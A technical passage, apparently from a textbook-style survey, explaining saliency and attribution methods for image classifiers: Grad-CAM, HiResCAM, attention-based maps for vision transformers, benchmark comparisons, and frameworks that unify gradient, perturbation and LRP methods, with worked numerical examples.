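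Satkiewicz and colleagues did not include the last column in the five measures they counted. PullbackAscent did worse on it than ordinary gradient steps in all three networks. The researchers suggest that this is because PullbackAscent reuses features that different classes share. The ostrich pictures show that it does respond to the class, and its correlation of 0.21 is far below that of the near-identical maps from the z⁺ rule. But as with guided backpropagation, which failed on this measure, the cleaner maps differ less between classes.

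## Derivatives taken at an inner layer

Another way to reduce speckle is to keep the ordinary chain rule but stop at one of the last convolutional layers. This gives a derivative for each unit in that layer instead of each pixel.

A unit in a late convolutional layer combines the outputs of many earlier filters, so it responds to a larger pattern, such as an animal's ear. Each filter's outputs also form a small picture, called a feature map, that shows where its pattern occurs. In many networks, fully connected layers then mix all the positions together. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) therefore chose the last convolutional layer in *Grad-CAM*, and found that maps from earlier layers located the object less well.

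Taking derivatives at an inner layer reduces the map's resolution. In the two-pixel network, the hidden units contribute 9 and −2 to the score of 7, as in the LRP example. Both units receive both pixels, so the hidden layer has only one position, and a map taken there cannot divide the 7 points between the pixels.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, takes five steps:

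1. Run the network and store the feature maps A¹, A² and so on of the chosen layer.
2. Pass the derivative of the class score back to that layer, which gives one derivative for every position in every map.
3. Average the derivatives over each map. The average is the map's weight, α.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Replace negative values with zero and enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

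In symbols, with Z positions in each map,

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij and Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Take two feature maps of 2 by 2 positions, followed by one fully connected layer without a bias. The derivatives are then simply that layer's weights:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map, activations | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | |
| First map, derivatives | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
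| Second map, activations | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | |
| Second map, derivatives | −1 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| 2 · first map − 1 · second map | 2 | 8 | −3 | −1 | |
| After ReLU | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | |

The ReLU sets negative values to zero because they probably belong to other classes in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the error in locating objects rose from 59.7% to 75.0% when they left the ReLU out.

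They also compared Grad-CAM with Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps on the ImageNet localisation task, using the same VGG-16 network. With one guess per image, the error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for the gradient maps. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with occlusion maps of 2,510 photographs was 0.254, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation, though 0.254 is still weak agreement.

A case with a biased classifier is more persuasive, because retraining gave independent evidence of the flaw that the maps suggested. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Adding female doctors and male nurses to the training set raised accuracy on more balanced test images from 82% to 90%.

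Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map. The result has finer detail but, like guided backpropagation, tends to reproduce the input image.

### Class activation mapping as a special case

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced for networks that end in global average pooling. Such a network reduces each feature map to its average and feeds the averages to one linear layer. Leaving out any bias, the score is

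S = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij = (1/Z) Σ_ij [Σ_k w_k A^k_ij]

The expression in square brackets is the CAM value at position (i, j), so the score is the average of the CAM map. The derivative of the score with respect to A^k_ij is w_k/Z at every position. Grad-CAM averages these equal derivatives, so its weight for A^k is also w_k/Z. Its weighted sum is therefore the CAM map divided by Z, and rescaling for display removes that factor.

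Suppose the two feature maps above came from such a network, with weights of 8 and −4. The CAM values would be 8, 32, −12 and −4, and their average, 6, would be the network's score. These values are four times the weighted sums in the table, so for this network the weighted sums add up to exactly the score.

CAM works without modification on networks that end in global average pooling, which include ResNets and many other common networks. Others need new final layers and retraining first. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared the methods, the modified VGG-16 had a classification error of 33.4%, against 30.4% for the original.

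### What averaging loses

The network in the table ends in a fully connected layer, which can give the same feature a different weight at each position. Its Grad-CAM map is misleading because the brightest position, the top right, has an activation of 4 that adds nothing to the score, since both derivatives there are zero. It is bright only because the first map has an average weight of 2, which comes entirely from other positions.

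Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the derivative at its own position and then adds up the maps:

HiResCAM_ij = Σ_k A^k_ij · ∂S/∂A^k_ij

| Before ReLU | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
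| Grad-CAM | 2 | 8 | −3 | −1 | 6 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 3 | −4 | 3 |

The HiResCAM values add up to exactly 3, which is the score. Because the second map's average weight is negative, Grad-CAM also misses the bottom left, which raises the score by 3.

HiResCAM is gradient times input, with the feature maps as the input. Draelos and Carin proved that it highlights exactly the positions that raise the score if the network ends in one fully connected layer and HiResCAM is computed at the last convolutional layer. With several fully connected layers, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee. With global average pooling, the two methods produce identical maps after rescaling.

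On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for the same network and scans. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network because it seemed to rely on the wrong organ.

Draelos and Carin also measured each method's distance from the "locations the model used" and reported exactly zero for HiResCAM. The distance is zero by construction, because those locations are defined by the same product of weights and activations that HiResCAM computes. Their comparison with hand-drawn object outlines is more informative. On a ResNet variant, Grad-CAM overlapped with the outlines slightly more than HiResCAM did (31.8% against 29.1%), and crowd workers judged its highlights larger for most kinds of object. Grad-CAM's averaging had spread the highlight over more of the object than the network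 used, which increases the measured overlap.

### Enlarging the map

VGG-16's last feature maps have 14 by 14 positions, so each one covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph. Software usually interpolates between these positions, which produces the smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM picture. Selvaraju and colleagues say one map missed the thin frames of bicycles because the grid is coarse.

Enlarging the map also assumes that the value at a position concerns the pixels directly beneath it. In VGG-16, the filters and pooling layers allow each of these positions to draw on a square 196 pixels wide, which is most of the photograph. Pixels near the centre of the square usually have more influence because more paths lead from them to the position, but this is not always so. HiResCAM's guarantee therefore applies only to positions in the last feature maps, not to pixels.

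### Attention instead of feature maps

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. A 224-by-224 photograph gives 196 of them. The network adds a class token, from which it computes the final scores. In each attention layer, every token takes in information from all the tokens, in amounts set by an attention matrix A. Row i contains the weights that token i gives to each token, and softmax makes them add up to 1. A layer has several heads, each with its own matrix.

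Grad-CAM needs adapting to vision transformers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that only the class token feeds the classifier, so the derivative for every patch is zero at the network's final output. They applied Grad-CAM to the last attention layer instead. A patch token's position is also a weaker guide to where its information came from than position in a convolutional network, because the token can pick up information from anywhere in the image.

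A simpler method, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers to trace how information reaches the class token. It never uses the class score, so it draws the same map for every class. Chefer and colleagues bring in the class by weighting attention with gradients:

1. For each attention matrix, compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every entry, ∇A, and the entry's relevance, R, using a version of LRP.
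2. Multiply the two entry by entry, keep the positive products and average them over the heads.
3. Add the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection around the attention layer.
4. Multiply the resulting matrices of all the layers together.
5. Take the class token's row, arrange its patch entries in a grid and enlarge it.

Suppose the class token gives two patches attention weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Rollout ranks the first patch higher for any class. If we use the attention weights in place of the relevance and multiply them by derivatives of 2 and −1 for "cat", the products are 1.0 and −0.3, so the map highlights only the first patch. If the derivatives for "dog" are −1 and 2, the products are −0.5 and 0.6, so the map highlights only the second.

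Chefer and colleagues removed pixels from the most important to the least and averaged the network's accuracy during the removal, so a lower score is better. Their method scored 17.0%, rollout 20.1% and Grad-CAM 34.1%. With plain attention in place of the gradient, their method still scored 18.2%, so the relevance values account for much of its lead over rollout. The gradient matters more when a picture contains two objects and the user wants a separate map for each.

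AttnLRP, from 2024, carries relevance through the attention layers with new LRP rules. One problem is that attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image: the attention weights and the information that the tokens pass on. For the product 2 · 3 = 6, gradient times input gives each factor 6, twice the correct total. AttnLRP gives each factor half, or 3. For softmax, it uses a first-order Taylor expansion. If z_j are the attention scores before softmax, a_j the weights after it and r the relevance, the rule simplifies to

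r(z_j) = z_j · (r(a_j) − a_j · Σ_k r(a_k))

A score therefore receives relevance only if its weight's relevance differs from that weight's proportional share of the total. If the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and their relevances are 3 and 1, neither score receives any relevance.

### How the methods compare on transformers

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 methods on eight networks with the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These are some of the results for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer:

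| Method | Brightest point in the object's box | Share of the map inside the object's outline | Change under small perturbations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | – |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.09 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |

Grad-CAM located objects best, but not on every kind of transformer. On EfficientViT-B2, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation, Grad-CAM's first two figures fell to 0.55 and 0.27. Nishankar and colleagues found that this network's last feature maps vary much less from place to place than those of Swin, a transformer on which Grad-CAM worked well. Across the eight networks, the rankings of the methods had an average correlation of only 0.35, so a method's success on a ResNet is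 a poor predictor of its success on other networks.

The benchmark is much less informative about faithfulness. Its main measure, which compares attributions with the effect of altering random sets of pixels, showed no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). The benchmark also left out Chefer and colleagues' method.

Patch-removal tests do show differences between methods. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of ImageNet photographs one by one, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and subtracted one average result from the other. Rollout scored 0.269, a version of LRP 0.340, the attention-based method AGCAM 0.369 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.382. AGCAM did slightly better than BiCAM when only the test that started with the most important patches was counted.

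Grad-CAM's good record at locating objects may not carry over to deletion tests. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a small transformer classified images of semiconductor wafers. On a deletion test where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as a random map at 0.480, while rollout scored 0.221. On a second set of industrial images, RISE, which covers random parts of the picture, did better than rollout. Studies may disagree about Grad-CAM partly because they applied it at different layers, since a transformer has no obvious counterpart to the last convolutional layer.

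AttnLRP has a different problem with newer transformers, because its published rules do not cover all their layers. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, found that using ordinary gradients in place of the missing rules made the total relevance vanish or grow several times too large. It can vanish because normalisation layers give the same output when their input doubles, so the products of gradient and input add up to zero. The maps still located objects well, because this was measured by whether a map's brightest point fell on the object, which does not depend on the total. HiLRP adds the missing rules, and on EfficientViT the brightest point of its maps fell on the object 97% of the time, against 55% for Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues warn that a fixed bright blob in the middle of the picture also does extremely well on this measure when the objects are large and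 central.

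## The formula the methods share and where they disagree

Most of the methods that assign a number to each pixel fit one expression, whether they smooth the gradient, integrate it or change the backward pass:

A_i(x) = m_i · (average over the points z in P of ∂^g S/∂x_i at z)

Each method is defined by its m, P and g. The multiplier m_i is 1, the pixel's value x_i, or its difference from a baseline, x_i − x_i′. P is the set of images at which the method takes derivatives. The backward rule g gives the number that replaces each activation function's slope in the chain rule. Ancona and colleagues wrote gradient times input, integrated gradients, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT in this form, and the other rows come from the definitions in earlier sections.

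| Method | Multiplier | Points | Backward rule | Two-pixel network at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | the image | slope | (8, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 1 | noisy copies of the image | slope | (6.98, 1.21) |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | the image | slope, with negative signals blocked | (6, 3) |
| Gradient times input | x | the image | slope | (8, 2) |
| ε-LRP | x | the image | output divided by input | (8, 2) |
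| Integrated gradients, black baseline | x − x′ | line from baseline to image | slope | (6.5, 0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, black baseline | x − x′ | the image | average slope between baseline and image | (6.5, 0.5) |
| Expected Gradients, baselines (0, 2) and (1, 0) | x − x′ | lines from all the baselines | slope | (4, 2) |
| Occlusion | x | a separate line for each pixel | slope | (8, 4) |

Occlusion belongs in the table although it takes no derivatives. Ancona and colleagues point out that the drop in score from setting one pixel to zero equals the pixel's value times the average derivative as that pixel alone rises from zero to its actual value. For the second pixel of the two-pixel network, the derivative is 3 up to a brightness of 1, and 1 from there to the pixel's brightness of 2, so the average is 2. Multiplying this average by the brightness gives 4, which matches the measured drop. Integrated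 gradients differs from occlusion only in that it brightens all the pixels together.

### Where the formula needs conditions

In Expected Gradients, each baseline has its own multiplier, so the multiplication has to happen before the averaging. Multiplying the average distance by the average derivative would give (3.75, 1.5) in the example instead of (4, 2). Bent paths, such as the one that gradually sharpens a blurred photograph, also require multiplying first, because a pixel's rate of change varies along them. SmoothGrad fits the formula only if it averages signed derivatives, so SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad do not fit.

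The rows for ε-LRP and DeepLIFT apply to networks in which no layer multiplies unit outputs together, as attention layers do. For ε-LRP, the ε in the denominator must also be small enough to ignore. Sarpong and Commey say that ε-LRP equals gradient times input only in ReLU networks without biases. The version described earlier does not need that condition, since it matched gradient times input in the two-pixel network, which has a bias.

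Guided backpropagation fits the formula least well. With the other rules, g depends only on what a unit received in the forward pass, so each path from pixel to score contributes a fixed amount. With guided backpropagation, g also depends on the sign of the signal coming back, which is a sum over many paths. Suppose one score sends a signal of 3 to an active ReLU and another sends −2. Separately, the rule passes on 3 and 0, for a total of 3. For the sum of the two scores, it passes on 1, so the map for the summed score differs from the two separate maps added together. RectGrad, a variant that Wang and colleagues describe, has the same property because it passes a signal only if the product of the signal and the unit's output exceeds a threshold.

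### Agreement on linear models

Suppose the score is linear, S = w·x + b. The derivative for pixel i is then w_i at every image, so the choice of points makes no difference. The backward rule makes no difference either, because there are no activation functions. With a zero baseline, every method in the table that uses a multiplier gives w_i·x_i, and the three methods without one give w_i. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT can also use other baselines, and their results then differ from those of gradient times input and ε-LRP, which cannot.

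Ancona and colleagues saw the same agreement in a shallow network trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, where all the multiplied methods gave equivalent results. They concluded that the network was behaving almost linearly, with each word contributing independently of its context.

### Sensitivity-n

When a model is not linear, the methods differ, and Ancona and colleagues proposed a property for comparing them. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group T of n input values, the attributions in the group add up to the score lost by removing the group:

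Σ_{i in T} A_i = S(x) − S(x with every value in T set to 0)

If n is the total number of inputs, this is completeness with a zero baseline. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition.

| Pixels removed | Actual loss | Occlusion | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Gradient times input, ε-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both | 7 | 12 | 7 | 10 |

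No pair of attributions could match all three losses, because Sensitivity-1 requires them to be 8 and 4, which add up to 12, and Sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 7.

Ancona and colleagues use this conflict to argue that none of the multiplied methods can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model is linear. In their proof, they state that a nonlinear model must have two inputs whose separate losses do not add up to their joint loss. This is slightly too strong, because the score x1² + x2 is nonlinear but its losses add up, and both occlusion and integrated gradients satisfy Sensitivity-n on it for every n. The obstacle is interaction, where the effect of one pixel depends on another. Since a deep classifier recognises objects from combinations of pixels, the conclusion still holds for the networks people want to explain.

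Ancona and colleagues then measured how closely each method's attributions matched the effect of removing input values. For each group size n, from one input value to about 80% of them, they drew 100 random groups, removed each group from the input, and computed the correlation between the drop in the network's score and the sum of the group's attributions. They averaged this correlation over a thousand samples from each dataset. The networks classified handwritten digits, small colour photographs, film reviews and, for Inception V3, ImageNet photographs.

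Occlusion best predicted the effect of removing very small groups of inputs, but its correlation with the effect fell steadily as the groups grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP to capture effects that involve many inputs at once. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether an attribution should be positive or negative, which they connect with the speckle in the maps. Integrated gradients averages over many images and DeepLIFT replaces the slopes, but neither change was enough to correct the signs in a large network.

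The correlation is a looser test than Sensitivity-n itself, because it stays the same if every attribution is multiplied by ten. The result also depends on what value replaces a removed pixel. The image values in these tests ran from −1 to 1, so setting a pixel to zero turned it mid-grey. This may explain a map of a handwritten zero in which integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty middle of the digit. When Ancona and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels one by one, the score changed faster at first with occlusion's ranking, but after about 20 pixels it had changed more with the integrated gradients ranking. Removing one background pixel adds a grey dot to the hole in the zero, which hardly matters, but removing many fills the hole.

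### Maps as linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe the methods as solutions to a fitting problem. Each method looks for the linear function g that best imitates the classifier over some neighbourhood of the image:

g* = the linear g that minimises the average of ℓ(S, g, x, ξ) over ξ

Here ξ is a random change to the image, the distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g approximates S on the changed image.

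For SmoothGrad, ξ is Gaussian noise added to the pixels, and the loss is the squared distance between the gradient of S and the weights of g. The weights that minimize the average loss over the noise are the mean gradient, which is SmoothGrad's map. As the noise shrinks to zero, this map becomes the plain gradient.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline needs a different kind of change. Each pixel gets a dimmer with settings from 0 to 1, and g is fitted to the settings instead of the brightness values. By the chain rule, the derivative of the score with respect to dimmer i is x_i times its derivative with respect to pixel i. Averaging this derivative while all the dimmers rise together from 0 to 1 gives integrated gradients. Averaging it over only a tiny range just below 1 gives gradient times input. The multiplier x_i in the shared formula therefore converts the derivative from score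 per unit of brightness to score per full turn of the dimmer.

| Method | Changes to the image | What the linear function has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | vanishingly small noise | gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | gradient |
| Gradient times input | all dimmers just below 1 | gradient with respect to the dimmers |
| Integrated gradients | all dimmers together, from 0 to 1 | gradient with respect to the dimmers |
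| Occlusion | one pixel switched off | loss in score |
| LIME | random sets of pixels switched off, with sets closer to the full image counting more | score |
| KernelSHAP | random sets of pixels switched off, with weights from game theory | score |

KernelSHAP's weights make the fit return the Shapley values, the average over all orders of changing one pixel at a time.

Han and colleagues say that guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, Grad-CAM, FullGrad, DeepLIFT and LRP do not fit this account. One reason is that DeepLIFT and LRP lack implementation invariance, whereas a linear fit depends only on the function the network computes. However, ε-LRP belongs in the table for pure ReLU networks, because there it equals gradient times input.

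### SmoothGrad and LIME

LIME explains a classifier without using its internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that one form of LIME gives the same map as SmoothGrad if both use enough samples.

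Their version, C-LIME, makes the copies by adding Gaussian noise, gives them all equal weight and fits a linear function by least squares. Because the noise in each pixel is independent, the fitted slope for pixel i is

A_i = cov(a_i, S(a)) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy. This is the ordinary regression slope, the covariance of pixel and score divided by the variance of the pixel. Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables, says that the covariance equals σ² times the average derivative of the score over the noisy copies. The slope is therefore that average derivative, which is what SmoothGrad estimates. A researcher who can run a classifier but cannot compute its gradients could in principle still obtain its SmoothGrad map.

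In practice, C-LIME would need many more samples than SmoothGrad. Agarwal and colleagues derived bounds in which the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of inputs for C-LIME. Least squares needs at least 150,528 runs to determine 150,528 separate slopes, while 50 gradients are often enough for SmoothGrad. The proof also does not cover LIME as people usually run it, because the standard software first sorts each feature's values into categories, and LIME can also limit how many features the explanation uses.

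### No method fits every neighbourhood

Near (1, 2), the linear function 8x1 + x2 − 3 matches the two-pixel network exactly. At (3, 0) it gives 21, but the network's score is 15. Another linear function could be more accurate at (3, 0), but none can be accurate everywhere. If brightness runs from 0 to 3, the linear function with the smallest worst-case error is 6.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 2.25, which is wrong by 2.25 at all four corners of the range.

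Han and colleagues turn this into what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve, which is 2.25 in the example. For every explanation, however accurate it is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d. To prove this, they find the image where the explanation's error is largest. By the definition of d, that error is at least d. They then take the line from the original image to that one as the new neighbourhood.

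The theorem shows that no method is best for every purpose, but a method may still work well on all the images a user cares about, because the new neighbourhood may consist of images that nobody wants to ask about.

Han and colleagues found that which methods did best depended on how they tested them. They explained networks that predicted life expectancy in different countries and whether borrowers would repay on time, then changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction moved. Integrated gradients, gradient times input, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP did best when they set features to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added Gaussian noise. The data were tables of 20 to 24 features, so the size of the effect may be different for photographs.

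Han and colleagues also recommend choosing methods that recover the model when the model is linear. For continuous inputs such as pixels, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad meet this standard because they return w. The multiplied methods fail because they return w_i·x_i, and Han and colleagues suggest dropping the multiplication from integrated gradients. But anyone who applies this standard has already assumed that an explanation should report sensitivities. The investor in the earlier example needs the products to see where the capital came from.

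A linear fit can also be accurate and still reveal little. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a user learns about a classifier from an explanation, given what the user already knew. Common explanation methods are uninformative if the user can assume little or nothing about the classifier, but become informative if the user knows that it is simple or robust. For example, countless functions have the gradient (8, 1) at (1, 2) and behave differently everywhere else. The gradient narrows down the behaviour around the image only if the user knows something about how quickly the slope can change.

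### Credit for joint effects

A linear function has no interaction terms, so a method that attributes the whole score to individual pixels must divide their joint effects among them. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, compare methods by how they divide these effects. They expand the score in a Taylor series around the baseline. Terms that contain one input make up that input's independent effect, and terms that contain several inputs make up interaction effects. Each attribution is a weighted sum of these effects, and the weights depend on the method.

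The total interaction effect can also be calculated from the scores with some inputs removed. In the two-pixel network, the score is 3 with only the first pixel, −1 with only the second, and 7 with both. The independent effects are therefore 3 and −1, which add up to 2, and the remaining 5 points are the interaction.

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3 + 5 = 8 | −1 + 5 = 4 | 12 |
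| Shapley value | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 7 |

Occlusion gives each pixel the full interaction, so its attributions add up to 5 points too many. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the two pixels. For polynomials, integrated gradients divides each term among its inputs in proportion to their powers, as it did with x1¹⁰⁰·x2.

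Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should cover nearly all the terms of the expansion, assign each effect only to the inputs involved in it, and divide each effect completely without counting any of it twice. In their analysis, integrated gradients, Expected Gradients, the Shapley value and DeepLIFT meet all three requirements. Occlusion fails because it counts interactions more than once, and the versions of LRP that separate positive from negative contributions fail because they credit some inputs for interactions that involve only other inputs. Deng and colleagues note that meeting the requirements does not make a method ideal. The requirements also do not determine how to divide an interaction among its inputs, since an equal split and a split by powers both meet them.

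The account's coverage of gradient methods has gaps. Deng and colleagues classify gradient times input as using only independent effects. But for the score x1·x2 at (1, 1), with a zero baseline, both independent effects are zero, while gradient times input gives (1, 1), which assigns the full interaction to each input and so counts it twice. The classification fails because the method takes its derivative at the image, while the expansion takes derivatives at the baseline.

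The theorem covers DeepLIFT one layer at a time and gives it the same formula as integrated gradients, although the two can differ in a network with two layers of ReLUs, as an earlier example showed. ReLU networks have no Taylor series across their kinks, so Deng and colleagues tested their formulas on polynomials and a small sigmoid network. The formulas for seven methods matched the actual attributions to within 3%, but the tests did not include DeepLIFT or LRP. The fourteen methods do not include the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, because these measure sensitivity and do not divide a score among the inputs.

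### What a disagreement can reveal

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy covers more methods than the other accounts, but it classifies them without deriving them from one equation. It describes each method by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, the distribution of changes to the input, and the rule for passing credit back through the layers. It also lists which axioms each method satisfies. The list marks Guided Integrated Gradients as linear and integrated gradients as continuous without conditions, but the earlier examples x1·x2 + 5·x1 and min(x1, x2) contradict these entries.

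The taxonomy is most useful for explaining why two correct maps can differ, for example because they use different baselines. With a zero baseline, the multiplied methods agree on every linear model, so any disagreement between them is evidence that the model is not linear over the range they cover. In the two-pixel network, gradient times input gives the second pixel 2 points and occlusion gives it 4, because a ReLU switches as that pixel darkens from 2 to 0. Neither map shows this switch by itself. Sarpong and Commey therefore go too far in concluding that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same choices.

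## Why the maps resemble the objects in the image

The bright pixels of a gradient map often fall on the object, although the definition of a derivative doesn't refer to objects. The simplest explanation is that the network learns during training to raise the "rooster" score when some pixels form a comb or a beak, so changing those pixels affects the score much more than changing the sky behind the bird.

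Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argue in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that training a linear model sets the weight on an input unrelated to the label to zero, because any other weight would only add error. This holds only if the input is also unrelated to the other inputs. Otherwise, a pixel can get a large weight because it cancels noise in another pixel, as Zintgraf and colleagues warned. A further problem is that two classifiers that use softmax can give the same probabilities but have very different gradients.

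### The same probabilities with a different map

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every image. The addition multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by exp(g(x)), which cancels. However, it changes the gradient of every logit by ∇g.

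In the two-pixel network with the second class T = 7x1 − x2, let g = −8x1 + 8x2:

| At (1, 2) | Original | With g added |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 7 and 5 | 15 and 13 |
| Probability of the first class | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the first logit | (8, 1) | (0, 9) |
| Gradient of the second logit | (7, −1) | (−1, 7) |
| Difference between the gradients | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The map for the first class used to highlight the first pixel and now leaves it black, although the classifier makes the same decisions with the same confidence. The change adds only one hidden unit, because g equals 8·ReLU(x2 − x1) − 8·ReLU(x1 − x2) and the network already contains the first of these ReLUs.

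This manipulation doesn't change the difference between two logit gradients or the gradient of a probability, because g cancels in both. The fine ripples described in the section on noise still affect both, and Srinivas and Fleuret point out that these ripples can easily dominate the gradient of the training loss when the classifier is very confident.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a large g. The derivatives of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, with respect to the logits sum to zero over the classes. Under plain gradient descent, the average of the last layer's weights over the classes therefore stays at its small random starting value. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks this average further. This makes the logits less arbitrary than the algebra allows, but it doesn't explain why their gradients look like objects.

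### Logits as densities

Srinivas and Fleuret look for an explanation in a different interpretation of the logits. Suppose a model assigns a probability density to every combination of an image x and a class c:

p(x, c) = exp(S_c(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the total equal to 1. Dividing p(x, c) by the sum over all classes gives the softmax formula for the probability of class c given a known image. Any softmax classifier can therefore also serve as a model of which images are typical of each class. If the classes are equally common, the log density of x within class c is S_c(x) plus a constant, so the gradient of that log density is the input gradient. If this implicit density were close to the real distribution of rooster photographs, the gradient would show how to make the image a more typical photograph of a rooster, and it would probably follow the shape of the bird.

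Training on labels does not require the density to be realistic. In the two-pixel network with a maximum brightness of 3, the white image (3, 3) has a logit of 24, so its density for the first class is e^17 times that of (1, 2). Training does not constrain the added function g either, because g changes the density the model assigns to an image without changing which class fits the image best.

To test whether the density affects the maps, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, a method of fitting densities that minimises the average of this quantity over real images:

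Σ_i ∂²S/∂x_i² + ½ Σ_i (∂S/∂x_i)²

The first sum is lowest when the score curves downwards around an image, and the second is lowest when the score is flat at the image, so together they put real images at peaks of the density. A second version, anti-score-matching, rewarded upward curvature up to a limit. A third version penalised only the size of the gradient.

Random images were changed step by step to raise one class's logit, to see what the networks treated as typical of that class. The GAN-test score is the percentage of these images that a separately trained classifier assigned to the intended class.

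| Training | Test accuracy | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

As the hypothesis predicts, the maps were clearest for score matching and the gradient penalty, and noisiest for anti-score-matching. Srinivas and Fleuret then replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's average value and measured the network's accuracy. Accuracy fell least for the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks and most for the anti-score-matched one.

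The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks might have been better at coping with missing pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used the maps of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove for the ordinary network. The maps from those two networks still worked better than the ordinary network's own. This control removes the first problem, but a map from a different network cannot show the quirks of the ordinary network. A map therefore seems to score well on this test by finding the object rather than by being faithful to the classifier.

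The results also don't show that the density is the cause. Score matching includes a penalty on the gradient, and that penalty alone gave better accuracy and a better GAN-test score, so smoothness may be enough. The GAN-test score also depended on the settings. Of the 13 combinations that kept a score-matched network above 70% accuracy, 12 beat the ordinary network's score, but one fell to 40.72%. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce a realistic density, though they suggest that the usual training algorithm may itself favour small gradients. They advise against using logit gradients as explanations unless the network was trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

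### Bright pixels where an object could have been

The gradient can also be large where there is no object. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) showed this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which pixels determined the class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the class, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the class. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

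Networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they relied on the digit. But the gradient maps of an ordinary ResNet and an ordinary fully connected network highlighted both the digit block and the pattern block.

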